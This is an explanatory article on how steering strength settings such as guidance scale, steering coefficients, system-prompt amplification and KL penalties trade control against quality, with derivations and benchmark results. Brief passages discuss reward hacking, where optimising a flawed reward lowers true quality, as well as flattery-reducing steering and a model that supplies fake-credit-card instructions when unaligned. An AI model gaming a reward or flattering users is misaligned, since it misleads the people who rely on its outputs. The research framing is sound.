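# How Steering Strength Trades Control Against Quality in Image and Language Models

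## What a strength setting is and how its effects are measured

A strength setting determines how hard a developer or user pushes a generative model towards a particular kind of output. It is usually a number, but it can also be a word in an instruction, such as "strongly". Image generators have a setting for how closely a picture should follow its prompt. Language models have separate settings for how much of a trait such as politeness to add, how much weight to give the opening instructions, and, in training only, how far the model may drift from its starting point. Raising any of these settings tends to produce more of the wanted property until something else gets worse, often the variety of the outputs or their intelligibility.

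The same strength setting can reduce variety much more for one prompt than for another. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts on FLUX.2, a family of image generators, at several values of the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. At 1, the neutral value, pictures of corgis in space vary widely in layout, light, pose and style. At 6.25, a recommended value for this model, every corgi is riding a bicycle in the same pose against a galaxy, and little varies except the lighting and the design of the bicycle. Pictures of houses keep much more of their variety, with different buildings and framing even at 13.

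A plot of some measured effect against the strength is a response curve, or dose-response curve.

### Where the four settings act

A diffusion model, the kind of generator in the corgi example, starts from random noise and cleans it step by step until a picture remains. At every step a neural network estimates the noise still present. Classifier-free guidance has the network produce two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and then goes past the prompted estimate in the direction that separates them:

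guided estimate = prompted estimate + s × (prompted estimate − unprompted estimate)

The guidance scale s affects sampling but does not change the network's weights. At s = 0, the prompt has its ordinary influence. The common convention uses w = 1 + s instead, so w = 6.25 for the corgi pictures corresponds to s = 5.25.

Steering vectors act inside a language model while it writes. The model passes each token, which is a word or piece of a word, through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token is represented by a long list of numbers called its activation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes a popular method that averages the activations at one layer over texts that show a trait, then subtracts the average over texts that do not. The method multiplies this difference by a steering coefficient α and adds the result to the activations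 for a new prompt. Setting α to 0 leaves the activations unchanged, and a negative α pushes away from the trait.

A language model's last layer outputs a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the middle logit by 2 increases its token's probability from 0.24 to 0.71. Each unit added to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by e, about 2.7, so a seemingly small increase can leave one token with nearly all the probability.

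The system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of a conversation to set the model's role. Operators can emphasise it in words, but the model's habits are strong: with instructions to play a six-year-old, it may still give the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, take that example and propose a numerical setting. They compute the logits twice, once under the custom system prompt and once under a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and exaggerate the difference:

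next-token probabilities = softmax(z_custom + κ × (z_custom − z_default))

This is the guidance formula with logits in place of noise estimates. κ = 0 gives the custom prompt its ordinary influence. (The symbol κ replaces their α, which would clash with the steering coefficient.)

The KL coefficient, β, is set during training, so trying another value means training the model again. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that its outputs earn a higher reward. Developers often subtract a penalty from that reward, equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the one they started with. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original, so strength is 1/β, the quantity that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses in its analysis.

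KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, has moved from another, p. It is the average of log(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and steering raises "yes" to 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Raising "yes" to 100 per cent increases the divergence to 0.69 nats. If "yes" had started at 1 per cent, the same final behaviour would give a divergence of 4.6 nats. Two models can therefore end up behaving identically with very different divergences from their starting points.

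### Control, coherence, diversity and capability

Control is how much the output shows the requested property. Coherence is how intelligible and well formed the output is, regardless of its content. Diversity is how much outputs for the same request differ from one another, and capability is performance on tasks the setting is not meant to affect, such as knowledge or arithmetic tests. Each is always compared with the reference distribution, which is what the model would produce at the neutral value. Researchers need all four measures because a model that answers every question with the same fluent compliment can score well on control and coherence but poorly on diversity and capability.

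Researchers usually measure control over text with a judge, another language model that scores each output. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4.1-mini to rate trait and coherence separately, each from 0 to 100. A judge's scores can be consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments and found that two, both in production use, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but favoured answers based on their position in the prompt. On one benchmark, correcting for chance lowered the judges' agreement scores by 34 to 41 percentage points.

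A judge's mistakes can also change the shape of a curve. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a small Gemma model towards "evil", the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of what the judge should not count, removed most of that rise.

The standard measure of control for images is the CLIP score. The CLIP model represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers (embeddings) in a common space, and the score is the similarity between a picture's embedding and its caption's. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) points out that the score is a single global figure, which doesn't show where a mismatch lies. *WeGenBench* (2026) adds that it mostly measures whether the requested objects and colours are present. The score therefore stays high when the colours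 of two objects are swapped.

Perplexity is an easily computed automatic measure of coherence. It is the exponential of cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text, so predictable text scores low. Text stuck in a loop also scores low, because it is very predictable. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), repetitive texts had an average perplexity of 1.25 and incoherent ones 13.24, with normal text in between. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a Qwen model steered strongly towards formal style wrote strings of "singular and singularly singular" at only 1.15 times its unsteered perplexity, far below the cut-off of 10 times for destroyed text. Well-formed text can also score high. Among the samples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the highest perplexity belonged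 to a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an odd place.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary web text. A tendency to repeat itself doesn't improve the model's score on this test, but the test doesn't evaluate text the model generates.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) summarises the features of a set of generated images and a set of real ones as two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and computes the distance between them, so lower is better. The score mixes quality with variety; *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) also reports precision for the fidelity of single images and recall for coverage. FID has well-known faults. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) lists sensitivity to resizing and JPEG compression, which can even improve the score of a degraded image,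 and *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) shows that how FID responds to better samples depends on which real images are used for comparison.

*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports that the generator MeanFlow had its best FID with guidance almost off, but that setting lowered both its CLIP score and its PickScore, a model's estimate of human preference. Choosing a guidance scale by FID alone would therefore probably produce pictures that people like less.

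Diversity is often reported as a Vendi score, which *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains as an effective number of distinct items. To compute it, one scales the matrix of pairwise similarities between outputs so that its eigenvalues λ sum to 1, then takes exp(−Σ λ log λ). Ten outputs score 1 if they are identical, 10 if they are wholly dissimilar, and 2 if they form two wholly dissimilar groups of five identical outputs. The score depends on the embedding model used to measure similarity, so *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed its scores with five embedding models and found that its conclusions held. A Vendi score also doesn't distinguish useful variety from nonsense, since ten unrelated pieces of gibberish can score as high as ten good ideas.

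Metzer and colleagues use the model's two noise estimates, rather than embeddings, to calculate how much variety guidance removes. For the ordinary sampler, the rank correlation between this figure and the Vendi score was only 0.46 to 0.53 across 100 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, so two reasonable measures of diversity can rank the same cases quite differently.

Steering experiments usually measure capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Leading models score above 90 per cent, and *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the test as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation matters less when comparing a model with its own steered copy, particularly for the small open models used in most steering experiments. A bigger concern is that models may have memorised some of the questions.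 *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found contamination in 13.8 per cent of 513 sampled questions, and accuracy fell by 7 points on average when the wording became indirect. A steered model might therefore still give memorised answers after losing some of the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Shapes of a response curve

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), a straight line fitted the steering response of Llama-3.1-8B well for all five moral concerns studied, so a single slope could replace the whole curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive an S-shaped curve for the probability of the target concept, which changes little at first, then a lot, then levels off. These results need not conflict, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight and a sweep over a narrow range of strengths may cover only that part.

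A curve can also rise and then fall. The probability of a single token related to the trait typically rises with α until tokens more strongly tied to the trait displace it. A composite score can rise and fall for a different reason. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) score one benchmark by the harmonic mean of concept expression, instruction-following and fluency. Such a score drops once fluency fails, even while the trait is still getting stronger.

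Cross-entropy on ordinary text rises with the square of the steering coefficient α near zero, whether α is positive or negative, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase. At very large α, cross-entropy levels off at a high value, because networks rescale their activations between layers. A very large steering vector then overwhelms the rest of the activation, and the output stops depending on the prompt.

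When strength is set in words, the output can change in steps. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to raise the share of time that a fictional team spent on innovation, describing the increase with one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten words produced five distinct median answers. The four weakest all gave 50 per cent, and "moderately" gave 45, less than "slightly".

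A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in individual responses. The responses in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) were mostly either on topic or completely derailed, so a mean score of 30 out of 100 describes almost none of them. A gradual fall in the mean may only reflect a growing share of derailed answers.

### Why raw coefficients cannot be compared

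Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that steering reached half its full effect at a coefficient of about 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from flattery, likewise got its largest effect on Gemma at 2,000, while some conditions on Qwen had already degraded at 500. The coefficients differ this much because activations differ in size between models. They also differ between layers of one model, so the same added vector can be small relative to the activations in one place and overwhelm them in another.

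A partial remedy is to state strength relative to the activation. Xenos and colleagues scale the vector by the norm (length) of each token's activation. This makes additive methods easier to compare, but other methods rotate activations within a plane or map them onto a target distribution, and an angle of rotation can't be expressed as a fraction of the norm. Even on a common scale, the strength needed for the same effect can differ between traits. Jin and colleagues use a learned controller whose strength setting is a "flow time". Reaching a trait score of 60 on one Qwen model took a flow time of 1.22 for "evil" and 0.61 for "hallucinating".

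The KL coefficient β has the same problem, because a value that is harmless on one task can severely hurt performance on another. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with β = 0.3 had a success rate within eight attempts of 0.825 on PantryPlan, a planning task, but 0.207 on MathIR, a mathematical one. A rival method that replays earlier solutions scored about 0.8 on both.

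It is better to plot results against something other than the coefficient. One option is to plot coherence against control, with each strength as a point on the curve, which shows how much coherence is lost for a given amount of control. Another is to plot effects against the KL divergence from the reference distribution. This helps because equal steering multipliers can disturb the distribution by quite different amounts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found that divergence rose roughly linearly with the multiplier, but the slope varied fivefold between cases. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures the divergence per unit of effect.

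KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In the yes-or-no example, reversing the order gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. Metzer and colleagues put the pushed distribution first, while *Pre-Intervention Prediction* puts the untouched one first. The divergence of one next-token choice is also a different quantity from that of a whole picture, and the two should not be plotted on one axis without some conversion. KL divergence does not measure whether the change was the intended one.

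### What "dose-response" carries over from pharmacology

Pharmacologists distinguish potency, how small a dose produces a given effect, from efficacy, how large the effect can become. They usually measure potency by the EC50, the dose that gives half the maximum effect. Pinto applies these terms to steering models in ordinary chat and as tool-using agents. Earlier work had reported the ratio between the effects in these two contexts at only one coefficient. For Llama-3.1-8B, that ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the coefficient, so measuring it at one coefficient could not show whether the agent's curve had shifted sideways (a change in potency) or flattened (a loss of efficacy).

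Using ratios, as with drug doses, also makes it easier to compare models. Moving from chat to agent work lowered the half-maximal coefficient from 2,320 to 1,434 in Gemma and from 33.0 to 20.6 in Qwen2.5-7B. The raw differences are 886 and 12, but in both models the agent coefficient was 62 or 63 per cent of the chat coefficient.

The analogy also fails in other ways. Unlike a milligram, which is the same quantity in every patient, a coefficient has no fixed meaning. Steering doses can be negative, and the neutral value of w is 1 rather than 0. Setting α back to zero restores the original model at once, whereas a model trained under a small β stays changed. Fitting the standard curves can also mislead. In one of Pinto's cases, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model working as an agent, the response reached 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43 because the text itself had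 collapsed. The fitting procedure still returned a midpoint of 37 and the largest positive shift in the study, a result Pinto discarded.

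## The formula that several strength settings share

Guidance, the KL coefficient and system-prompt amplification act at different points in a model, but in the ideal case one formula describes what each does to the output. It also describes steering vectors in a simplified model. Start from the reference distribution p_ref and give every possible output x a score T(x) for how well it matches the target. At strength s, the new distribution is

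p_s(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(s × T(x)) / Z(s)

Dividing by Z(s), the sum of the numerators over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is an exponential tilt of the reference distribution, or tilt for short. At s = 0, the tilt is the same as the reference distribution. Each unit increase in s multiplies the odds of one output against another by e raised to the difference between their scores, so if one output scores 3 points higher, its odds against the other grow by a factor of about 20 per unit.

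The formula is useful because it gives the minimum KL divergence from the reference distribution required to reach a given average score, whatever the method.

### Why nothing beats the tilt

Let q be any distribution over outputs, whatever method produced it. Its cost C is KL(q ‖ p_ref), and its gain A is the rise in the average score compared with p_ref. Putting the formula for p_s into the definition of KL divergence gives

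KL(q ‖ p_s) = KL(q ‖ p_ref) − s × (average T under q) + log Z(s)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So

KL(q ‖ p_ref) ≥ s × (average T under q) − log Z(s)

with equality only when q is the tilt. This is the Gibbs variational bound. Now suppose that some other distribution has the same cost as the tilt. The two sides are equal for the tilt but not for its rival, so the rival must have a lower average score. Metzer and colleagues prove this for image guidance and point out that it covers every sampler, every guidance rule and every fine-tuned version of the model.

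Differentiating log Z(s) once gives the average score under p_s, and differentiating it twice gives the variance of that score. A small increase in s therefore raises the gain at a rate equal to the variance, and it raises the cost at s times that rate. Dividing the second rate by the first gives

dC/dA = s  and  d²C/dA² = 1/Var(T)

where the variance is the one at the current strength. The strength is thus a price: at s = 2, a little more average score costs 2 nats per point. The price rises with s, so each further gain costs more than the last. It rises gently while the outputs still differ a lot in score and steeply once nearly all of them score the same. A plot of the lowest possible cost against the gain, known as the frontier, is therefore convex.

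### A worked example

Suppose a model has four possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the highest-scoring response is also the least likely.

| Strength s | Probabilities of the four responses | Mean score | KL cost (nats) | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.24, 0.32, 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 3.8 |
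| 2 | 0.02, 0.07, 0.26, 0.65 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.72 | 1.2 |

Increasing the strength from 0 to 1 raises the mean score by 1.01 and the KL divergence from the original distribution by 0.53 nats, or about 0.5 nats per point. The divergence grows by about 1.4 nats per point from strength 1 to 2, and by about 2.7 nats per point from 2 to 4. Over the last 0.06 of a point, it would grow by about 5 nats per point. The total divergence can't exceed ln 20, or about 3.00 nats, because in the limit only the fourth response remains, and it started with a probability of one in twenty.

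The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which equals the Vendi score if the four responses are completely dissimilar. It rises at first because the tilt evens out the four probabilities by s = 1, then falls as stronger tilts concentrate probability on one response. Mild steering can therefore add variety when the best responses start out rare, even though the KL divergence is already rising. If the best responses had been the most common, variety would have fallen from the start.

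### The score in each setting

In classifier-free guidance, the reference is the model's ordinary distribution for the prompt. A diffusion network's noise estimate is proportional to the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, so combining two noise estimates amounts to combining two log-densities. Writing p_c for the density with the prompt and p_u for the density without it, the guided estimate follows the gradient of

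(1 + s) log p_c − s log p_u = log p_c + s × log(p_c/p_u)

Apart from the normaliser, this is the logarithm of a tilt whose score T is log(p_c/p_u). By Bayes' rule, T equals the log-probability of the prompt given the picture, up to a constant. Guidance therefore favours pictures that make the prompt easy to guess.

The same score explains why guidance reduces coverage of the model's full range. Metzer and colleagues measure lost coverage as KL divergence from the distribution without a prompt. Because T is the log-ratio between the distributions with and without the prompt, the coverage lost to an ideal tilt is exactly the gain plus the cost, A + C. On this measure, a better match to the prompt counts as lost coverage, and the distance from ordinary sampling adds to the loss.

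For training with a KL penalty, T is the reward and s is 1/β. Dividing the penalised reward by β gives s × (average reward) − KL. By the Gibbs bound, this is at most log Z(s), and only the tilted distribution reaches that maximum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that using a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty gives the same family of distributions.

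Only the product of s and T enters the formula. Multiplying every reward by ten and β by ten leaves the ideal result unchanged, so β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. This is one reason a β that suits one task can be wrong for another.

Since changing β changes only an exponent, one trained model contains much of the information about what other values of β would have done. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, exploit this by mixing the logits of a reference model and a model trained at β:

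λ × z_trained + (1 − λ) × z_reference

Without further training, the mixture approximates a model trained at β/λ, although running two models doubles decoding time and memory. The mixture can also be written as z_trained + (λ − 1) × (z_trained − z_reference), which is the guidance formula with s = λ − 1. In the paper's example, a user asks a Zephyr model how to make a fake credit card. The model gives instructions at λ = 0 and advises strongly against the idea at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still objects, but its words begin to run together.

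System-prompt amplification tilts the choice of each token. A logit is a log-probability plus a constant that the softmax ignores, so the formula that Dong and colleagues use is equivalent to

new probability of a token ∝ p_custom × (p_custom/p_default)^κ

The reference is the next-token distribution under the custom prompt, and T is the log of the ratio of a token's probability under the custom prompt to its probability under the default prompt. At κ = 1, a token with a 10 per cent chance under the custom prompt and a 1 per cent chance under the default has its weight multiplied by ten. A token that is equally likely under both keeps its weight, but its probability falls after normalisation.

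A steering vector gives the formula exactly if only a linear map W separates the steered activation from the logits. Adding αv to an activation h gives the logits

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

and exponentiating them multiplies each token's original probability by exp(α × (Wv)_z), where (Wv)_z is what one unit of the vector adds to the logit of token z. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this form for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Their vector is a difference between two average activations, so multiplying it by W gives a difference between two average sets of logits. T is then the token's log-odds, M(z): its average log-probability after texts that show the trait, minus its average after texts that do not.

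Their proof stops at the formula. Combining the formula with the Gibbs bound also shows that, among all next-token distributions with the same KL divergence from the unsteered one, the steered distribution has the highest average M. This guarantee is limited because a high average M does not ensure good text. If the target is joy, for example, a distribution that puts all its weight on "ecstatic" could have a very high average M without producing a joyful paragraph.

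*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar law for whole concepts. It assumes that a model represents concepts as nearly orthogonal directions in its activations. The log-odds of one concept against an alternative then change in proportion to the size of the steering vector. If the alternatives are "trait" and "no trait", the probability of the trait follows an S-curve as the vector grows.

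### What a small push costs

The variance of the score hardly changes when s is small, so the rates above simplify to

A ≈ s × Var(T)  and  C ≈ ½ × s² × Var(T)

with the variance now taken under the reference distribution. Doubling a small strength doubles the gain and quadruples the cost. Eliminating s gives A ≈ √(2 × Var(T) × C), so the gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence.

In the four-response example, the variance at s = 0 is 0.79. At s = 0.1, the approximation predicts a gain of 0.079 and a cost of 0.0039 nats, close to the exact values of 0.082 and 0.0042. At s = 4, it predicts a gain of 3.15, though no method could add more than 2.25, and a cost of 6.3 nats, more than twice the possible maximum.

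Experimenters noticed the square-root pattern before theorists explained it. According to Liu and colleagues, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward in reinforcement learning rose linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the gain in reward can't exceed √(2σ² × KL) if rewards under the reference model have sub-Gaussian tails, which means roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve with variance σ². A better algorithm can't exceed this limit, but the limit can be higher if the reference model's rewards have fatter tails, which add a term proportional to the KL divergence.

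Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the ceiling with an exact equation for the tilt at any strength:

s × A = KL(p_s ‖ p_ref) + KL(p_ref ‖ p_s)

At s = 1 in the worked example, the two divergences are 0.53 and 0.48, which add up to the gain of 1.01. If the reward is Gaussian under the reference model, the two divergences are equal and the square-root law holds at every strength. Researchers can estimate the whole frontier before any training by using the reference model's own responses. The estimates usually stabilized with fewer than a thousand responses per prompt, though very high strengths needed more because a few high-reward responses then dominate the average.

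For steering, the quadratic law measures strength better than the length of the vector does. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, study vectors added just before the logits. To a first approximation, the KL divergence for one token is half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. Two vectors of equal length can therefore produce very different divergences, and a vector that raises every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. They search for vectors that raise a reward, penalising each by this estimate. Their method reached the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, with diversity and coherence similar to ordinary selection among several responses.

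The law also explains why Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that cross-entropy rises quadratically near α = 0. In their simplified model, the extra cross-entropy is the average KL divergence between the original and steered next-token distributions. For small α, it is approximately α² times half the variance of M, averaged over contexts. Since a KL divergence is never negative, no nonzero α can improve that model's prediction of ordinary text.

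### Where the formula fails

Image samplers follow the tilt's gradient but do not produce the tilted distribution. The formula defines a separate tilt at each noise level, and adding noise to a tilted set of clean pictures does not give the tilt of the noisy pictures. A sampler has to carry one picture through all the levels, so it drifts away from the ideal tilt. In a one-dimensional illustration by Metzer and colleagues, the sampler leaves probability on a cluster of outputs that the tilt would remove. Their theorem splits the sampler's total cost into three parts: the cost of an ideal tilt with the same gain, the distance between the sampler's final pictures and that tilt, and a non-negative amount due to the sampler's path. The frontier is therefore a lower bound on the cost for a given gain, and in experiments with real image models, samplers lie above it.

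Training also falls short of the frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the frontier with actual results on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a small Pythia model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, achieved substantially less reward than the frontier allows at every KL budget tested. Best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the frontier throughout, but at the high-KL end it needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt.

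For text, much of the difficulty comes from writing one token at a time. The ideal tilt has a single normaliser for all complete responses, but system-prompt amplification and logit mixing normalise again at every token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a related case, that these two ways of normalising give different results. Multiplying the token probabilities leaves a product of normalisers in the denominator, and this product generally depends on the tokens the model has already chosen.

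*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example in which probabilities are raised to a power to favour text that the model already finds likely. This is a tilt with the text's own log-probability as its score. Suppose a model can write AB, BA or BB, with relative weights of 8, 5 and 5. Squaring the weights of the complete texts gives 64, 25 and 25, which raises the probability of AB from 44 to 56 per cent. If the squaring is done token by token instead, the first choice is between A, with a weight of 8, and B, with a combined weight of 10. These become 64 and 100, so the probability of AB falls to 39 per cent, even though AB is the most likely text.

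To avoid this, a sampler would have to account for what can follow each candidate token. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the correct rule for this kind of sharpening gives extra weight to tokens whose continuations are more predictable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) notes that sampling a single token exactly from a reward-tilted distribution requires summing over every possible continuation, whose number grows exponentially with the remaining length.

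Choosing among complete responses avoids that sum. Khalaf and colleagues generate a random number of responses, based on a Poisson distribution, and keep the one with the highest reward. If rewards are uniformly distributed, this method's KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilt with the same average reward.

A more basic limitation is that steering vectors generally cannot produce a reward tilt over complete responses. This holds even when the vector can differ at each position in the response, as Entesari and colleagues allow, because the vectors do not adapt to what the model has written so far. The formula also breaks down at very large α. The tilt would keep concentrating probability on the tokens with the highest M, but the normalisation layers in real networks make the output level off. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models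 at the final layer, the tokens that became most probable tended to have extreme log-odds, but this was generally not the case when they steered at intermediate layers, where developers more often steer.

Even a perfect tilt optimises only the measured score, which can differ from the true one. Suppose that a reward model scores the fourth response in the worked example highly but the response is really worthless, so that the true scores are 0, 1, 2 and 0. The average true score rises from 0.60 at s = 0 to 0.88 at s = 1, then falls to 0.60 at s = 2 and 0.11 at s = 4, while the average measured score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as strength increases, which makes the best strength easier to find if some measure of true reward is available.

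Emphasis written into a prompt has no such formula. Replacing "slightly" with "strongly" changes the text that the model reads, but the new word need not multiply the effect of the old one. A tilt's average score can never fall as s rises, because its rate of change is a variance, which is never negative. Stronger wording doesn't always produce a stronger effect, as the out-of-order responses in Tabach's experiment showed.

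## Guidance scale in image models: prompt match against naturalness and variety

In image models, researchers can compare the ideal tilt with what a real sampler does. Guidance uses two noise estimates at every step, and researchers can use the same estimates to calculate how much guidance improves prompt match and how far it moves the pictures from the model's ordinary output.

### One guidance step

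Each step starts with a noisy picture and a known noise level, σ. In most current models, the picture at this stage is a compressed array of numbers, not pixels. DiT-XL/2, an older generator that takes class labels such as "zebra" instead of written prompts, uses an array of 4,096 numbers. The network estimates the noise in the array twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the estimates using the guidance formula.

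Suppose the prompted estimate for one number in the array is 0.5 and the unprompted estimate is 0.4. The guided estimate is then 0.5 at s = 0, 0.8 at s = 3 and 1.5 at s = 10. At any positive s, it exceeds both of the network's estimates.

The sampler multiplies the guided noise estimate by σ and subtracts the result from the noisy picture, which leaves a guess at the clean picture. It then moves the noisy picture part of the way towards that guess, to a slightly lower noise level, and repeats the process. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. The last guess is the output. Guidance roughly doubles the computation because the network runs twice per step.

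The same rule applies to the guesses at the clean picture:

guided guess = prompted guess + s × (prompted guess − unprompted guess)

If the noisy picture contains a vague four-legged shape and the prompt asks for a zebra, the prompted guess may have faint stripes that the unprompted guess lacks. Guidance strengthens the stripes and any other difference between the two guesses, such as a grassy background.

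### From the first sweep to current defaults

In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol guided diffusion models with the gradient of an image classifier, a second network that they had to train separately on noisy images. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier, so it might raise classifier-based quality scores without improving the images. They trained a single network to make predictions both with and without the class label by removing the label from a random share of the training examples. Shares of 10 and 20 per cent worked about equally well, and 50 per cent worked worse.

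They then generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures at each of a range of strengths and calculated two scores. One was FID, for which lower is better. The other was the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier recognises individual pictures with confidence. These are some of the results for pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, sampled in 256 steps:

| Strength s | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
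| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both FID and the Inception score. Beyond about s = 0.3, the pictures became easier to recognise but FID worsened, and by s = 1 it was worse than with no guidance. The Inception score rose by 79 between s = 1 and s = 2, but by only 44 between s = 2 and s = 4.

Developers now recommend much stronger guidance than the FID optimum in that experiment. The example code in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the official page for a model with 4 billion parameters, sets w to 4, which is s = 3. Qwen uses the same value in its example for Qwen-Image, and Hugging Face's *Krea 2* page gives a guidance scale of 4.5 for that model's base version. Recommendations can differ even for one model, since Metzer and colleagues describe w = 6.25 as a recommended scale for FLUX.2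 4B. (FLUX.2 is no longer the newest family: Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists support for FLUX.3 from October 2026.)

Distilled models, which developers train to produce pictures in far fewer steps, are an exception. The example in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein 4B* uses four steps and a guidance scale of 1. The low scale does not restore the variety of an unguided model, and Black Forest Labs says the base version's outputs are more diverse. This is probably because distillation builds the effect of guidance into the model's weights.

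The higher defaults make sense if users care more about prompt match than about FID. In a sweep on *PixelModel v6*, a small text-to-image model, FID was best at w = 3, at 23.6, and worsened to 26.9 at w = 8. The CLIP score, which measures prompt match, rose from 29.65 at w = 2 to 30.43 at w = 3 and was still rising at w = 8, though the step from w = 7 added only 0.01. Real photographs scored 30.05 with their own captions, lower than the generated pictures from w = 3 upwards, so a still higher CLIP score is weak evidence of a better picture.

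### Calculating gain and cost from two predictions

FID and CLIP scores depend on outside networks. Metzer and colleagues instead use the two measures defined earlier, which come from the image model itself and are both in nats. Their alignment gain is the rise in the average of T, the log-ratio log(p_c/p_u), which acts as an implicit classifier built from the model's two predictions. A gain of 1 nat means that this classifier's probability for the prompt is about 2.7 times as high as before, on a geometric average. Their perception cost is the KL divergence from ordinary prompted pictures.

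A diffusion model does not output p_c or p_u, so the calculation uses the difference between its two guesses at the clean picture. At each step, one squares the difference for every number in the array and adds up the squares. One then multiplies this sum by the step's increase in the signal-to-noise ratio, 1/σ², and adds the results over all steps. The average over many runs at strength s is the accumulated disagreement, I_s, and it gives both quantities:

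gain = ½ × (1 + 2s) × I_s − ½ × I_0

cost = ½ × s² × I_s

The formulas work because the guided sampler follows the same random process as the ordinary one, except for an added push equal to s times the difference between the guesses. If the disagreement were 10 at every strength, the gain would be 10 nats at s = 1, 20 at s = 2 and 40 at s = 4, and the cost would be 5, 20 and 80. In real models the disagreement changes with s, so the curves must be measured for each request.

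Guidance makes both predictions anyway, so a user can calculate these figures during normal sampling with almost no extra computation. The ideal frontier takes much more, because for each noise level and strength, Metzer and colleagues run a long random walk that settles into the tilted distribution, then average the squared disagreement there. This took about 20 GPU-hours for one DiT-XL/2 class and about 200 for one FLUX.2 prompt, compared with 1 to 7 for a sampler's curve.

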